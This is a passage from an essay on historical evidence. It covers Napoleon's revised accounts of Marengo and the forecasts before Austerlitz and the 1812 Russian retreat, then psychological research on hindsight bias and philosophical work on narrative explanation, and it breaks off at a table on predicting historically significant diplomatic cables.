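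The French did not hold Castel Ceriolo, the hinge of the supposed wheel, all afternoon, as the story requires. General Carra Saint-Cyr, who led the attack on the village, wrote to the minister of war in October 1800 that he had taken it while the army was retreating and had then made his own retreat in good order. The officers of his brigade said they left when they saw that the French had abandoned the plain to their left and that they were the last on the field. Monnier reported that his men held out for an hour, got no reinforcements and withdrew. Melas reported that his troops had retaken the village. Furse uses these papers to put the French withdrawal from the village at about three o'clock, two hours before Desaix arrived. Marmont, who was there, dismissed the story of the wheel as "pure supposition and invention conceived after the events". He remembered the army going straight back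 along the main road, the way it had come.

Napoleon also changed smaller details. An officer named de Castres, who annotated the accounts of 1803 and 1805, noted that Napoleon was annoyed with Monnier for staying with his reserve regiment when the rest of his division attacked. So Napoleon replaced Monnier's name in the narrative with Carra Saint-Cyr's. The Relation also came with plans of the troops' movements, which army surveyors had drawn up under General Sanson. The surveyors could measure the distance from Marengo to Castel Ceriolo precisely, but had no way to measure where a regiment had stood five years earlier. A reader who finds the roads and streams on such a map accurate may then trust the troop movements as well.

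Chandler traces these adjustments through Napoleon's years as First Consul and emperor and into his exile on St Helena, where he dictated his memoirs. Chandler thinks Napoleon wanted to give the impression of "a personal triumph in which everything was foreseen". Napoleon also played down the rival general Jean Moreau, whose victory at Hohenlinden in Germany that December did more than Marengo to end the war. According to a French history published by Buchet-Chastel (2024), the only part of the campaign that went as planned was the Austrian collapse, and it happened in Germany rather than Italy.

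Napoleon and his staff changed the evidence about Marengo before anyone read it, so even a fair-minded reader of the Relation would have got the battle wrong. This differs from hindsight bias and related errors, which distort how people read evidence. Antoine-Henri Jomini, one of the most respected military writers of the nineteenth century, believed that Napoleon had left Carra Saint-Cyr in Castel Ceriolo on purpose. The historian Mathieu Dumas believed that the Austrians never retook the village. Both men may have reasoned well from the evidence they had.

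Readers can guard against this by asking how likely the document would be if its story were false. Berthier described a planned wheel at Marengo when there was none, and he would have done the same if there had been one. His account therefore shouldn't change the odds that the retreat was planned, and neither should ten later histories that repeat it.

Historians, like rulers, can improve the record. Adolphe Thiers, the French historian whom Tolstoy attacked, wrote that Desaix guessed his orders before they reached him and marched to Napoleon's rescue. Marmont and Desaix's aide Savary both recalled in their memoirs that Desaix stopped when he heard the guns and waited for instructions. But General Boudet, who commanded the division under Desaix, wrote soon after the battle that his men were marching away from the battlefield, towards Pozzolo Formigaro, when the order to return arrived. Furse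 accepts Boudet's account but apologises for taking any credit from Desaix. In his memoirs, published in 1828, Savary recalled Napoleon taking out his watch and asking him when he had left Desaix, but he gave his own answer only as "such and such an hour".

Some writers even quote the order of recall, in which Napoleon begs Desaix to come back "in the name of God". The Duke of Valmy printed it on the word of a general, who had heard about it from a young Hungarian orderly who said he had seen the note in Desaix's hand. The Italian captain Pittaluga rejected it, arguing that Napoleon did not write in such a desperate tone. The chain of witnesses is a good reason to doubt the note. Pittaluga's argument is weak, because Napoleon's reputation for never being desperate rests partly on documents that he himself had corrected.

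The army's own files eventually discredited the official version. *Campagne de l'Armée de réserve en 1800* (Cugnac, 1901), a volume of nearly 600 pages from the French general staff's historical section, allowed readers to compare the officers' reports with the printed accounts. The reports are incomplete, however, and Cugnac could find none by the officer who commanded the Guard, the unit about which the official writers told some of their most exaggerated stories.

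### What Napoleon predicted at Austerlitz

Napoleon beat a larger army of Russians and Austrians at Austerlitz, in what is now the Czech Republic, on 2 December 1805. *The Battle of Austerlitz in War and Peace* puts the French at just over 70,000 men and the allies at about 85,000, with losses of 9,000 for the French and 15,000 for the allies. The allies planned to go around the French right flank and cut Napoleon off from Vienna.

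On the evening before Austerlitz, French officers read a proclamation to the troops. In the surviving text, Napoleon told his soldiers that the enemy would march to turn his right and would expose a flank in doing so. The next morning the allies marched to turn his right, and Napoleon attacked through the space they had left in their centre.

After Marengo, though, the date on one of Napoleon's papers is not enough to show when he wrote it. Many soldiers remembered the evening before Austerlitz, when they lit straw torches to cheer the emperor as he rode through the camp. Their memories make it very likely that officers read them a proclamation, but don't confirm each sentence of it. Most readers first saw the proclamation in print, after the victory. A copy that left headquarters before the fighting began, such as one in a regiment's order book or a soldier's letter home, would show what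 it said before the battle. The bulletin that Napoleon issued after the battle is plainly weaker evidence. In it he describes himself watching the allies' march on the afternoon of 1 December and saying that their army would be his before the next evening.

The forecast was also less daring than it looks. Allied columns were already moving towards the French right on 1 December, in view of the French outposts, so Napoleon was partly reporting what he could see. But he had helped bring about this movement by pulling his troops off the Pratzen Heights, the high ground in the middle of the battlefield, a few days earlier and by leaving his right looking weak. These were visible acts that gave up good ground, and they make more sense if he expected the allies to come round that side.

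Napoleon's orders for the battle are better evidence than the proclamation because he had little reason to write routine instructions with posterity in mind. On the evening of the 1st, he told Marshal Soult to have his three divisions across the stream in front of him by seven in the morning, ready to advance in echelon (staggered one behind another, like steps), with the right-hand division leading. So by the night before the battle, Napoleon had a plan to attack with Soult's corps.

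The battle departed from Napoleon's plan in several ways. Only two of Soult's three divisions climbed the heights, because the third spent the day helping Marshal Davout's tired men hold the villages on the right. Napoleon had hoped the heights would be empty, but one allied column had started late and was still there, and the French had to fight hard for the ground. The Russian Imperial Guard then counter-attacked and broke a French battalion. According to *The Battle of Austerlitz in War and Peace*, Napoleon had meant to turn the allies and push them into the lakes and swamps to the south, and neither side's first plan went precisely as intended. He won by a counter-attack through the centre that was similar but not identical to his plan.

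Such differences are some evidence that the documents are genuine. Someone who invents a plan after a battle will usually make it match what happened, as Berthier did with Marengo. A plan that is right about the enemy's march but wrong about the details looks like the work of someone who didn't know the outcome.

Tolstoy prints the proclamation in *War and Peace*, including the line about the flank. He also puts Napoleon on a hill above the fog, watching the Russians leave the heights as he had expected. *The Battle of Austerlitz in War and Peace* therefore overstates the point in calling the French plans wholly absent from the novel. But the Russian outposts hear shouting and see lights, and Tolstoy uses the proclamation mainly to explain that the noise is French soldiers cheering.

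Tolstoy leaves out the work that turned a forecast into a victory. He does not describe how Napoleon gave up the heights, how Davout's men marched more than 100 kilometres from Vienna in about two days, or how the marshals went on directing the attack after Napoleon gave his signal. He also doesn't mention the years in which Napoleon had reorganised the French army. He sends young Nikolai Rostov across the battlefield with a message for Kutuzov or the tsar, and Rostov can't find a single commanding officer, but Tolstoy includes no French messenger for the reader to compare him with.

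In *War and Peace*, the allied planner Weyrother hears that the French have put out their fires and suggests that they may be retreating. Five years earlier, before Marengo, Napoleon had drawn the same conclusion about the Austrians when he saw no fires around Alessandria. Desaix arrived at five o'clock and rescued Napoleon from his mistake, and readers laugh at Weyrother partly because nobody rescued him.

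### What the Russians planned in 1812

Tolstoy dismissed the papers that foretold a Russian retreat as hints that people remembered only because they matched what happened. Dominic Lieven, a British historian, disagrees in *Russia Against Napoleon* (2009), which draws on the Russian archives. He argues that Tsar Alexander and his war minister, Barclay de Tolly, expected to retreat, had good reasons to do so and prepared for it over two years.

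The earliest important document is a memorandum that Barclay gave Alexander in March 1810, more than two years before the invasion. Barclay pointed out that Russia's western frontier was long and had almost no fortresses. He proposed that the army fall back, fighting as it went, to a line along the rivers Dvina and Dnieper. The enemy would move further from his stores, and the Russians would leave him no grain, cattle or carts. Barclay then spent money on fortresses along that line.

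Intelligence from Paris strengthened the case for retreat. Alexander Chernyshev, a young Russian colonel whom Napoleon liked, was paying a clerk in the French war ministry for regular reports on the army's strength, and the diplomat Karl Nesselrode was sending political reports. Tsar Alexander and Barclay therefore knew roughly how many men Napoleon could bring, and that a battle on the frontier would probably give him the quick victory he wanted. In May 1811 the tsar wrote to the king of Prussia that he would copy the methods that were wearing out the French in Spain, by avoiding pitched battles and retreating to fortified camps.

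In the spring of 1812 Petr Chuikevich, an officer in Barclay's intelligence department, set out the argument most fully. He argued that Napoleon needed big battles and a short war, so Russia should deny him both. The army should retreat, harass the French with its superior light cavalry and accept the loss of whole provinces as long as it stayed intact. It should fight a decisive battle only when the enemy had worn himself down.

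Barclay's and Chuikevich's proposals were more than stray hints, because both men wrote before the invasion and gave reasons, and Barclay was the minister who would have to carry out the policy. Tolstoy was wrong if he meant that nobody had planned any retreat. Even his strongest evidence, the fortified camp at Drissa, fits the plan quite well, because Drissa stands on the Dvina, the river to which Barclay had proposed to withdraw. When Napoleon crossed the frontier in June, Barclay's army left Vilna without a battle and marched to Drissa as arranged.

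But Drissa is only about a third of the way from the frontier to Moscow. The Prussian general Pfuel's plan was for the army to stop there and hold the French while Prince Bagration's smaller army attacked them from the side. The Russians gave the camp up in mid-July because it was a trap and Bagration was too far away to do his part, and Barclay improvised from then on.

Other Russians wanted to attack. Alexander had considered invading Napoleon's Polish satellite state in 1811, and Bagration was still asking to attack in the spring of 1812 and wrote furious letters about Barclay throughout the withdrawal. When the two armies met at Smolensk, the generals agreed on an offensive, and Barclay began one in early August but then lost confidence in it. No known document contains a plan to give up Moscow. Kutuzov assured the city's governor that he would defend it, fought at Borodino to do so,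 and decided to abandon it at the council at Fili on 13 September, one day before the French entered.

Lieven's side has a good answer to some of this. Retreating without a battle was so unpopular that Alexander and Barclay could hardly announce it, and most officers, including Bagration, never heard the full reasoning. Their protests show what the army wanted rather than what the war minister intended. This argument is acceptable because the secret plan itself has survived, with dates. Without such a document, anyone could explain away contrary evidence by supposing that a plan was secret.

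The Russian plan specified no positions beyond those reached in July. But if a plan can also be a principle, such as keeping the army alive and letting distance and hunger weaken the French, then Barclay followed it well past Smolensk, while his generals accused him of cowardice and treason. He deserves credit for that. Tolstoy is right to criticise the historians who described a single scheme to lure Napoleon to Moscow and ruin him there, because they applied a plan for the first 300 kilometres to the whole campaign.

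### How to test a document that fits the result

Historians can put four questions to any paper that seems to foretell a victory.

The most basic test is whether the plan dates from before the result. A date on the page is not enough, because whoever rewrites a document can also change its date. Stronger evidence is that the paper left its author's hands early, as Alexander's letter to the king of Prussia did. Memoirs fail this test even when they are truthful. Armand de Caulaincourt, Napoleon's ambassador in Russia, recalled Alexander telling him in 1811 that he would retreat to the far end of Siberia before he signed a bad peace. Alexander probably did say something like it, but Caulaincourt was writing after the war, when he knew which remarks had turned out to matter. The same test applies to legends. Carra Saint-Cyr wrote his letter about Castel Ceriolo after the battle but before Berthier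 published the Relation, so he could not have been arguing with Berthier's story.

A document should also be specific if it is to count as evidence of foresight. In June 1812 Count Rostopchin, the governor of Moscow, assured Alexander that a Russian emperor would be formidable in Moscow, terrible in Kazan and invincible in Tobolsk. This could pass for a forecast of a long retreat, but it would have suited almost any war, whereas Barclay named particular rivers.

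As Tolstoy's complaint about hints implies, a historian also needs to know how many papers predicted something else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a paper by the war minister has a 50% chance of matching the campaign if the army was following his plan, and a 5% chance if it was not. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which is strong evidence. But suppose nineteen other people also sent in papers, each with a 5% chance of matching by luck, and we learn only that at least one of the twenty matched. The chance of that is 81% if the army was following the minister's plan and 64% if it was not, so the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.3 and the match is very weak evidence. To get back to 10, the historian has to choose the war minister's paper before looking for a match, which is the reason to start with the person who gave the orders.

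The last question is whether the commander followed the plan when he gave his orders. An army may take the actions recommended in a paper that nobody read, in which case the paper was a good forecast but had no influence. The most useful evidence comes from moments when the plan conflicted with something else the commander wanted. Barclay gave up Vilna and burned his stores without a battle, as his memorandum required. At Marengo, Napoleon marched out of a fortified position despite a letter that predicted victory there.

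## Hindsight bias: how a known result comes to look foreseeable

A historian who distrusts Berthier's Relation and reads only papers from before the battle of Marengo still knows who won. Psychologists have found that people who know a result tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand and how easily someone could have predicted it. They call this *hindsight bias*. It affects how probable a result seems, unlike outcome bias, which affects how good a decision seems.

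Research on hindsight bias grew partly out of a military case. After Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, many Americans blamed the naval commander there, Admiral Husband Kimmel, for missing warnings that looked obvious afterwards. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in a 1962 book that these warnings had been hard to pick out from a mass of irrelevant signals before the attack. In *Hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes that her book strongly influenced his doctoral research. He wanted to demonstrate the bias by experiment and to separate it from what people really learn from a result.

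### The war against the Gurkhas

The main experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 article. In the best-known experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with facts in favour of each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders had learned to fight on plains, and British officers became careful only after some bad defeats.

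Fischhoff randomly divided 100 English-speaking students into five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a sentence that stated an ending as fact, with a different ending for each group. The British had won, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

| Ending | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read this ending |
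|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with Hebrew-speaking students and with three other passages, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about psychotherapy patients. This gave him 24 comparisons between students who had read an ending and students who had not. In all 24, the students who thought the ending had happened judged it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They gave it roughly double the odds, and the odds tended to rise most for the endings that had seemed least likely.

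The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. Among the Hebrew speakers, those who believed the British had won rated the caution the officers had learned late at 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those who had read no ending. Tolstoy complained that historians notice the hints that fit the event, and these students did much the same when they gave more weight to a fact that fit the ending they had read.

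### Reasonable learning from a result

The students in this experiment may not have made a mistake. Fischhoff himself pointed out that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars could properly raise his estimate of their chances after they won a fifth war.

A single result can also be informative. Suppose a reader can't tell from the passage how strong the British were. She thinks it equally possible that they had a 20% or a 60% chance of winning, so her overall estimate is 40%. Then she learns that they won. A victory is three times as probable if the higher figure is right, so she should give that figure three times as much weight as the lower one, which raises her estimate of their chance to 50%. This rational increase is about as large as the average one in Fischhoff's experiment.

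But the new figure is her estimate of the chance the British really had. If someone asks what she would have said before the war, the right answer is still 40%. A critic judging a commander's decision needs the earlier figure.

Fischhoff therefore ran another experiment in which he gave 80 students the passages with endings attached and told them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". Most of the effect remained. The students' estimates for the endings they had read were 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who had read no ending.

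The Gurkha passage produced almost no hindsight bias this time. Students who tried to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among students who had read no ending. Those who tried to ignore a Gurkha victory rated it slightly less likely than the uninformed students did. Fischhoff could find no explanation except chance variation between small groups. He may be right, since the other three passages produced an average rise of almost 12 points, but the Gurkha passage, the most famous of the four, still provides the weakest evidence in this experiment.

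In another experiment, closer to what historians do, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who did not know how the events had ended. On average, students who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than students who had not. They assumed that people without their knowledge had seen what they could see. A historian who knows that the Austrians attacked at Marengo may similarly think that Napoleon should have been suspicious when he saw so few campfires the night before.

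### Remembering a forecast

In early 1972, before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974, *I Knew It Would Happen*) asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to write down their original estimates again. If students had forgotten an estimate, they gave the one they thought they would have made at the time. They then said which of the events they believed had happened.

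Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to recall the probabilities they had given to events in earlier forecasts. Among students whose errors leaned one way, about three quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. The figure was 67% when students recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they thought had not happened, with only 57% tending to remember lower probabilities than they had given. The researchers suggest that people may hardly notice when something fails to happen.

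The students remembered forecasts that made the outcomes look less surprising than their original forecasts did. They believed that about 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but they remembered giving very few of the events that happened a probability below 30%. Fischhoff and Beyth thought this would stop people learning from their mistakes. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, and will again be unprepared when the next 30% event happens.

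An honest memoirist can therefore misremember a forecast. Caulaincourt, for instance, may have remembered Tsar Alexander's remark about Siberia as firmer than it was. Napoleon, dictating his account of Marengo on St Helena at least fifteen years after the battle, may have believed some of his own embellishments.

### What people mean when they say they knew it

In *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of a field that had produced more than 800 papers, Roese and Vohs separate three kinds of belief. *Memory distortion* is a false memory of one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), as in the Nixon study. *Inevitability* is the belief that the result had to happen. *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted it. A 2010 experiment by Steffen Nestler and colleagues suggested that these beliefs can change separately, though Roese and Vohs say the evidence is still sparse.

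The distinction matters for generals because these beliefs don't all raise the winner's reputation. If the French were bound to win at Austerlitz whoever led them, Napoleon's commander effect was zero and he deserves less credit. If anybody could have foreseen that the allies would march around the French right, his forecast is less impressive and Weyrother looks more foolish. Tolstoy belittled Kutuzov in the same way with his remark about the dull boy of thirteen.

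Hindsight bias leads a historian to give a winning commander too much credit when he assumes the commander foresaw what looks foreseeable now. It can also make the commander's plan look safer than it was. If a plan had a 40% chance of success but a historian who knows it worked estimates 60%, he will overrate the decision. The same historian will probably underrate a losing commander's plan that had the same 40% chance.

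People's wishes also influence which belief they adopt. Roese and Vohs report that people who felt in control of something that went badly tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, while bystanders are more likely to say they knew. For example, after Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. A beaten general and the officers who watched him lose may therefore disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the defeat, even if all of them are sincere.

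### How knowing the result changes the estimate

Fischhoff favored the explanation that people immediately combine the result with everything else they know. Someone who reads that the British won connects this with the rest of the passage, so the Gurkhas' small numbers seem more important, and their bravery and the difficult mountains less so. If she is later asked how likely a British victory was, she relies on the facts as she now weighs them. She can't just disregard the result, because she didn't notice it changing how important the other facts seemed.

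Later researchers call this *knowledge updating*. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which people learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen and then wrote down their thoughts about the company. Their thoughts mostly fitted the result they had learned.

Updating may be a side effect of a useful ability. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) discuss their group's earlier finding that people misremembered their estimates for some objects after learning only the true values of other, similar objects. The same people also got better at estimating new objects. They had learned something general about the subject, and their memory of what they used to think had changed with it.

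Another explanation is *anchoring*, in which people start from a prominent number and don't move far enough from it. A reader who knows that the British won may start by putting their chance of winning at 100%, think of reasons they might have lost, and stop adjusting too soon. Someone trying to recall an old forecast may start from what she believes today and make the same mistake.

A third explanation is *sense-making*. According to *I knew it all along*, people look back for possible causes of the result, search mainly for those that fit it, and give these more weight than things that pointed elsewhere. This produces a causal story that leads only to what happened, which they mistake for the situation as it looked beforehand. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards. Someone who starts at the exit may never notice where a person coming from the entrance could get lost.

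Roese and Vohs say that a surprising result can increase hindsight bias through sense-making, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. The late French recovery at Marengo ought to remind readers how uncertain the battle was, but Berthier removed the surprise by describing a planned wheel. Knowledge updating and anchoring could also have affected his readers, since these explanations of the bias don't rule each other out.

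### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that the average person who knows a result gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't.

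Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. This corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.35, so the two teams nearly agree. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated that the bias might change the decisions of anywhere from nobody to between 7% and 27% of people, depending on the conditions.

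Both analyses found especially large effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Battles are real events with good or bad outcomes, so the typical effect for them may be below the overall average.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records that in 2021 Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in which readers try to ignore the ending, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60. The same team also replicated a related 1977 paper, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40, according to the catalogue's entry for it, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

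But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 Brazilians, after publicly registering their plans, and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and those who did not. When they combined all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, from 2024, but that study also covered depressive symptoms and its result is worded almost identically, so it may use the same data.

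Results also vary between countries, and nobody has fully explained why. *Hindsight Bias Around the World* reports on 225 internet users from four continents. The bias was large in every sample except the German and Dutch ones, where it was absent. The researchers thought the exceptions might be due to something particular to their questions and participants.

The pooled studies suggest that the bias is very likely real, but its size in any particular passage is hard to predict. An error of about ten percentage points could make a gamble look like an even bet, though it could not by itself make a reckless attack look like a certain victory. A historian who attributes a lucky blunder to genius has therefore probably made other mistakes too.

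### Historians and the other endings

Roese and Vohs list about a dozen fields in which researchers have found hindsight bias, including medicine, auditing, lawsuits and elections. Military history is not on the list. Fischhoff used a military passage, but his readers were students who spent 20 to 30 minutes on the questions and knew little about the war.

Expertise may not reduce hindsight bias much. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who knew the subject, but Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies of expertise and a stricter definition of an expert, found no such relation. Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise offers no general protection.

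Historians have some advantages over Fischhoff's students, because they have years instead of minutes and other historians will check their work. Writing in groups may also help. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2020) found that Wikipedia showed less hindsight bias than individuals did (*Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*).

Above all, historians can search archives for forecasts made before the result. These serve the same purpose as Fischhoff's uninformed group, because they show how things looked to someone who did not know the ending. For example, Melas's premature report of victory at Marengo shows how the battle looked to an experienced general that afternoon. A historian who thinks the French recovery was predictable has to explain why Melas did not predict it.

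A large archive gives historians more material for a convincing story, and more convincing stories produce more hindsight bias. Even a large archive has gaps, and *Predicting The Past* (2026) describes how historians often have to guess what the missing evidence would have shown. A historian who knows the ending may easily fill a gap with something that leads to it. He can't unlearn the ending, and trying to ignore the result did little to help Fischhoff's students.

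As a remedy, Roese and Vohs recommend explaining how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Their average combines many methods, so one of them could still work, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from any of them.

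The method can also backfire. In several experiments, people who had to think of ten ways for a different result to happen became more convinced that the actual result was foreseeable, while those who had to think of two became less convinced. Ten explanations are hard to find, and people mistook the difficulty for a sign that other results were improbable. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three.

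Roese and Vohs report that a counterfactual built on one satisfying cause can strengthen hindsight bias. "The French would have lost if Desaix had been two hours later" reminds the reader that the French could have lost Marengo, but it also gives a neat reason why they won. Describing two or three ways the battle could have ended differently is safer. At four o'clock, the Austrians might have broken the French at San Giuliano before Desaix arrived. Or his division might have arrived on time and failed, with no exploding wagon and no cavalry on the enemy's flank. For each alternative, the historian should use only what someone could have known at four o'clock, which rules out most of what the officers wrote that evening.

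## Narrative explanation: how the ending selects the story

A history of Marengo that used only what people knew at four o'clock would be fair to both generals, but it would report an Austrian victory. The historian would also struggle to decide what to include. Rain must have delayed guns on many days that spring, but historians mention the storm that delayed Desaix's division only because they know the division came back and rescued the French.

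### The ideal chronicler

The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that historians can't do without knowledge of how events turned out, and shouldn't want to. He imagined an *ideal chronicler* who knows and records everything as it happens, including people's thoughts, but doesn't know the future. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on the argument, goes through Danto's main example. In 1618 the chronicler could record that rebels in Prague had thrown the emperor's officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last.

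Danto called "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" a *narrative sentence*. Van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025) that such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. It is true only if both events happened.

A historian might write of Marengo, "On 13 June, the day before the battle, Napoleon wrongly sent away the general who would save him." A chronicler writing on the 13th could have recorded that Napoleon sent Desaix south. He could not have written "the day before the battle", because there had been no battle, or "who would save him", which became true only late the next afternoon. If "wrongly" means that Napoleon had misread Melas, the chronicler could have written it that evening, provided that Melas had already decided to attack. If it means that the order turned out badly, the chronicler would have had to wait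 for the result. Neither meaning shows that Napoleon chose badly on the evidence he had.

Some verbs refer to a future result without requiring that it happen. Danto called these *project-verbs* because they describe what someone is trying to do. "Desaix is marching to block the Genoa road" was true on the 13th, although he never blocked it. On the evening before Austerlitz, the chronicler could have recorded that Napoleon was planning to attack and had predicted an allied march round his right. No one could write that he had "correctly predicted" the march until it happened the next day.

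Danto saw nothing wrong with describing events in this way. The philosopher Louis Mink, whom van den Akker quotes, agreed that plans are "miscarried" and battles "decisive" only in retrospect. But Danto admitted that historians have some freedom to choose which later events to connect with an earlier one. Marengo is the great event of 1800 in a history of how Napoleon kept power, but Moreau's victory at Hohenlinden matters more in a history of how the war ended.

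Narrative explanation goes wrong when it treats a description of what someone did as a claim about what he meant to do. Van den Akker accepts the historian Quentin Skinner's rule that we can't say a person meant something he could never have accepted as a description of his aim. For example, Frederick, the Elector Palatine, sought money and allies to secure the crown of Bohemia, and helped bring about thirty years of war without intending to.

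It is easy to assume that a winning commander planned the outcome, though few people would credit Frederick with planning a catastrophe. "In September 1812 Kutuzov marched to the camp from which he would later force Napoleon back onto the Smolensk road" is a fair narrative sentence. But saying that he marched there in order to force Napoleon back is a claim about his thoughts in September, and it needs evidence from that month.

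### Stories that fit too easily

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about chance, is more suspicious of stories than Danto was. In *The Black Swan* (2007) he gave the name *narrative fallacy* to fitting a causal story to a sequence of facts and then trusting it more than the facts allow. He thinks people do this partly because facts are easier to remember when a reason links them. In an example he borrows from the novelist E. M. Forster, "The king died, and then the queen died of grief" is easier to remember than "the king died and the queen died", but it is less likely to be true because it adds a cause.

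Each uncertain step in a story makes the whole story less likely to be true. Suppose a historian thinks Melas lost at Marengo because he left the field early. For this to be right, his absence must have slowed the pursuit, the slow pursuit must have given Desaix time to form up, and Desaix must have needed that time to win. If each step has a 70% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A reader who finds every step likely will probably believe the story, even though it is more likely to be false than true.

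The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took up Taleb's term in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He argued that people judge a story by how well its parts fit together and seldom ask what is missing, so knowing little can make it easier to build a coherent story. He also thought that popular stories give too much weight to talent and intentions and too little to luck, and focus on a few striking events while ignoring the many things that failed to happen. In one of his examples, a history of Google can make its founders' decisions look like a series of brilliant moves. Kahneman writes that a year after starting the company, they were willing to sell it for less than a million dollars, but the buyer thought the price was too high.

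Taleb and Kahneman don't contradict Danto, because he was explaining what kind of sentence historians write, and a narrative sentence can be false. "The king died a month before the queen" describes an earlier event by reference to a later one. "The king's death killed the queen" does the same but also claims a cause, so a historian has to check whether she had already been ill for years.

### Judging people by a future they could not see

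Another misuse of endings is to judge people in the past "as though they too should have known what was to come". The literary critic Bernstein (1994) coined the term *backshadowing* for this in *Foregone Conclusions*, adapting it from foreshadowing, in which a novelist plants early signs of what will happen. He was writing about the Jews of Austria and Germany, whom many historians and novelists had blamed for failing to see the Nazi genocide coming. His friend Gary Saul Morson also uses the term, in *Narrative and Freedom* (1994), for foreshadowing that a writer adds after the fact.

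Bernstein gives an example from a biography of Franz Kafka. After mentioning the birth of Kafka's sister in 1889, the biographer adds that a customs inspector named Hitler had a sickly son earlier that year, and that the child survived. In 1889 this had nothing to do with the Kafkas. Bernstein compares the remark with Danto's joke that nobody came to Madame Diderot and told her, "Unto you an encyclopaedist is born."

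Biographers of generals do something similar. Many tell how the young Napoleon directed a snowball fight at his military school. Thousands of boys have directed snowball fights, and the story seems significant only because this boy became an emperor.

Backshadowing differs from Danto's narrative sentences because it passes judgement on people. Danto would let a historian write that Weyrother, the allied planner at Austerlitz, drew up the plan that ruined the allied army. But the historian can claim that Weyrother should have foreseen this result only on evidence that was available to Weyrother. Bernstein asks historians not to treat the ending as fixed in advance or judge people by it. He doesn't ask them to pretend that they don't know it, which he doubts they could do.

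According to Swanson's 1995 review of the book, foreshadowing suggests that the result was inevitable, and backshadowing suggests that it was predictable. Psychologists who study hindsight bias separate the same two beliefs. But backshadowing is a fault in writing, and a writer could use it deliberately, for effect, without having the bias.

As a remedy, Morson and Bernstein propose *sideshadowing*, which means showing what else might have happened at each moment. This can also mislead. Bernstein writes that several other outcomes might have happened "with equal plausibility", but that is often untrue of battles. When 60,000 men trap 20,000 against a river, a historian who writes as if either side could easily have won gives the winning general credit for a risk he didn't take.

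### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto's chronicler can't know which events will matter, but perhaps he could guess well. Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested this in *Predicting history* (2019), using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979.

Decades later, the department's official historians chose documents for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a published record of American foreign policy. They included 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%, and the researchers counted these as the historic ones.

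Two historians read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 kinds of marking that diplomats had put on them, then used these to score each cable as an estimate of how important it had seemed at the time. For example, a "secret" classification and the codeword for messages that needed the attention of the president or secretary of state both raised a cable's score. Signs of routine administration lowered it.

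The researchers also built a machine-learning model to stand in for the ideal chronicler. It used thousands of features, including the subjects discussed in the text. They trained it on the cables of 1973–78, labelled by whether the historians had chosen them, and then tested it on those of 1979. Only 168 of the 321,654 cables from that year were historic.

The table gives the results for 1979. *Precision* is the share of picked cables that were historic, and *recall* is the share of historic cables that the method picked.

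| Method | Cables picked | Historic cables among them | Precision | Recall |
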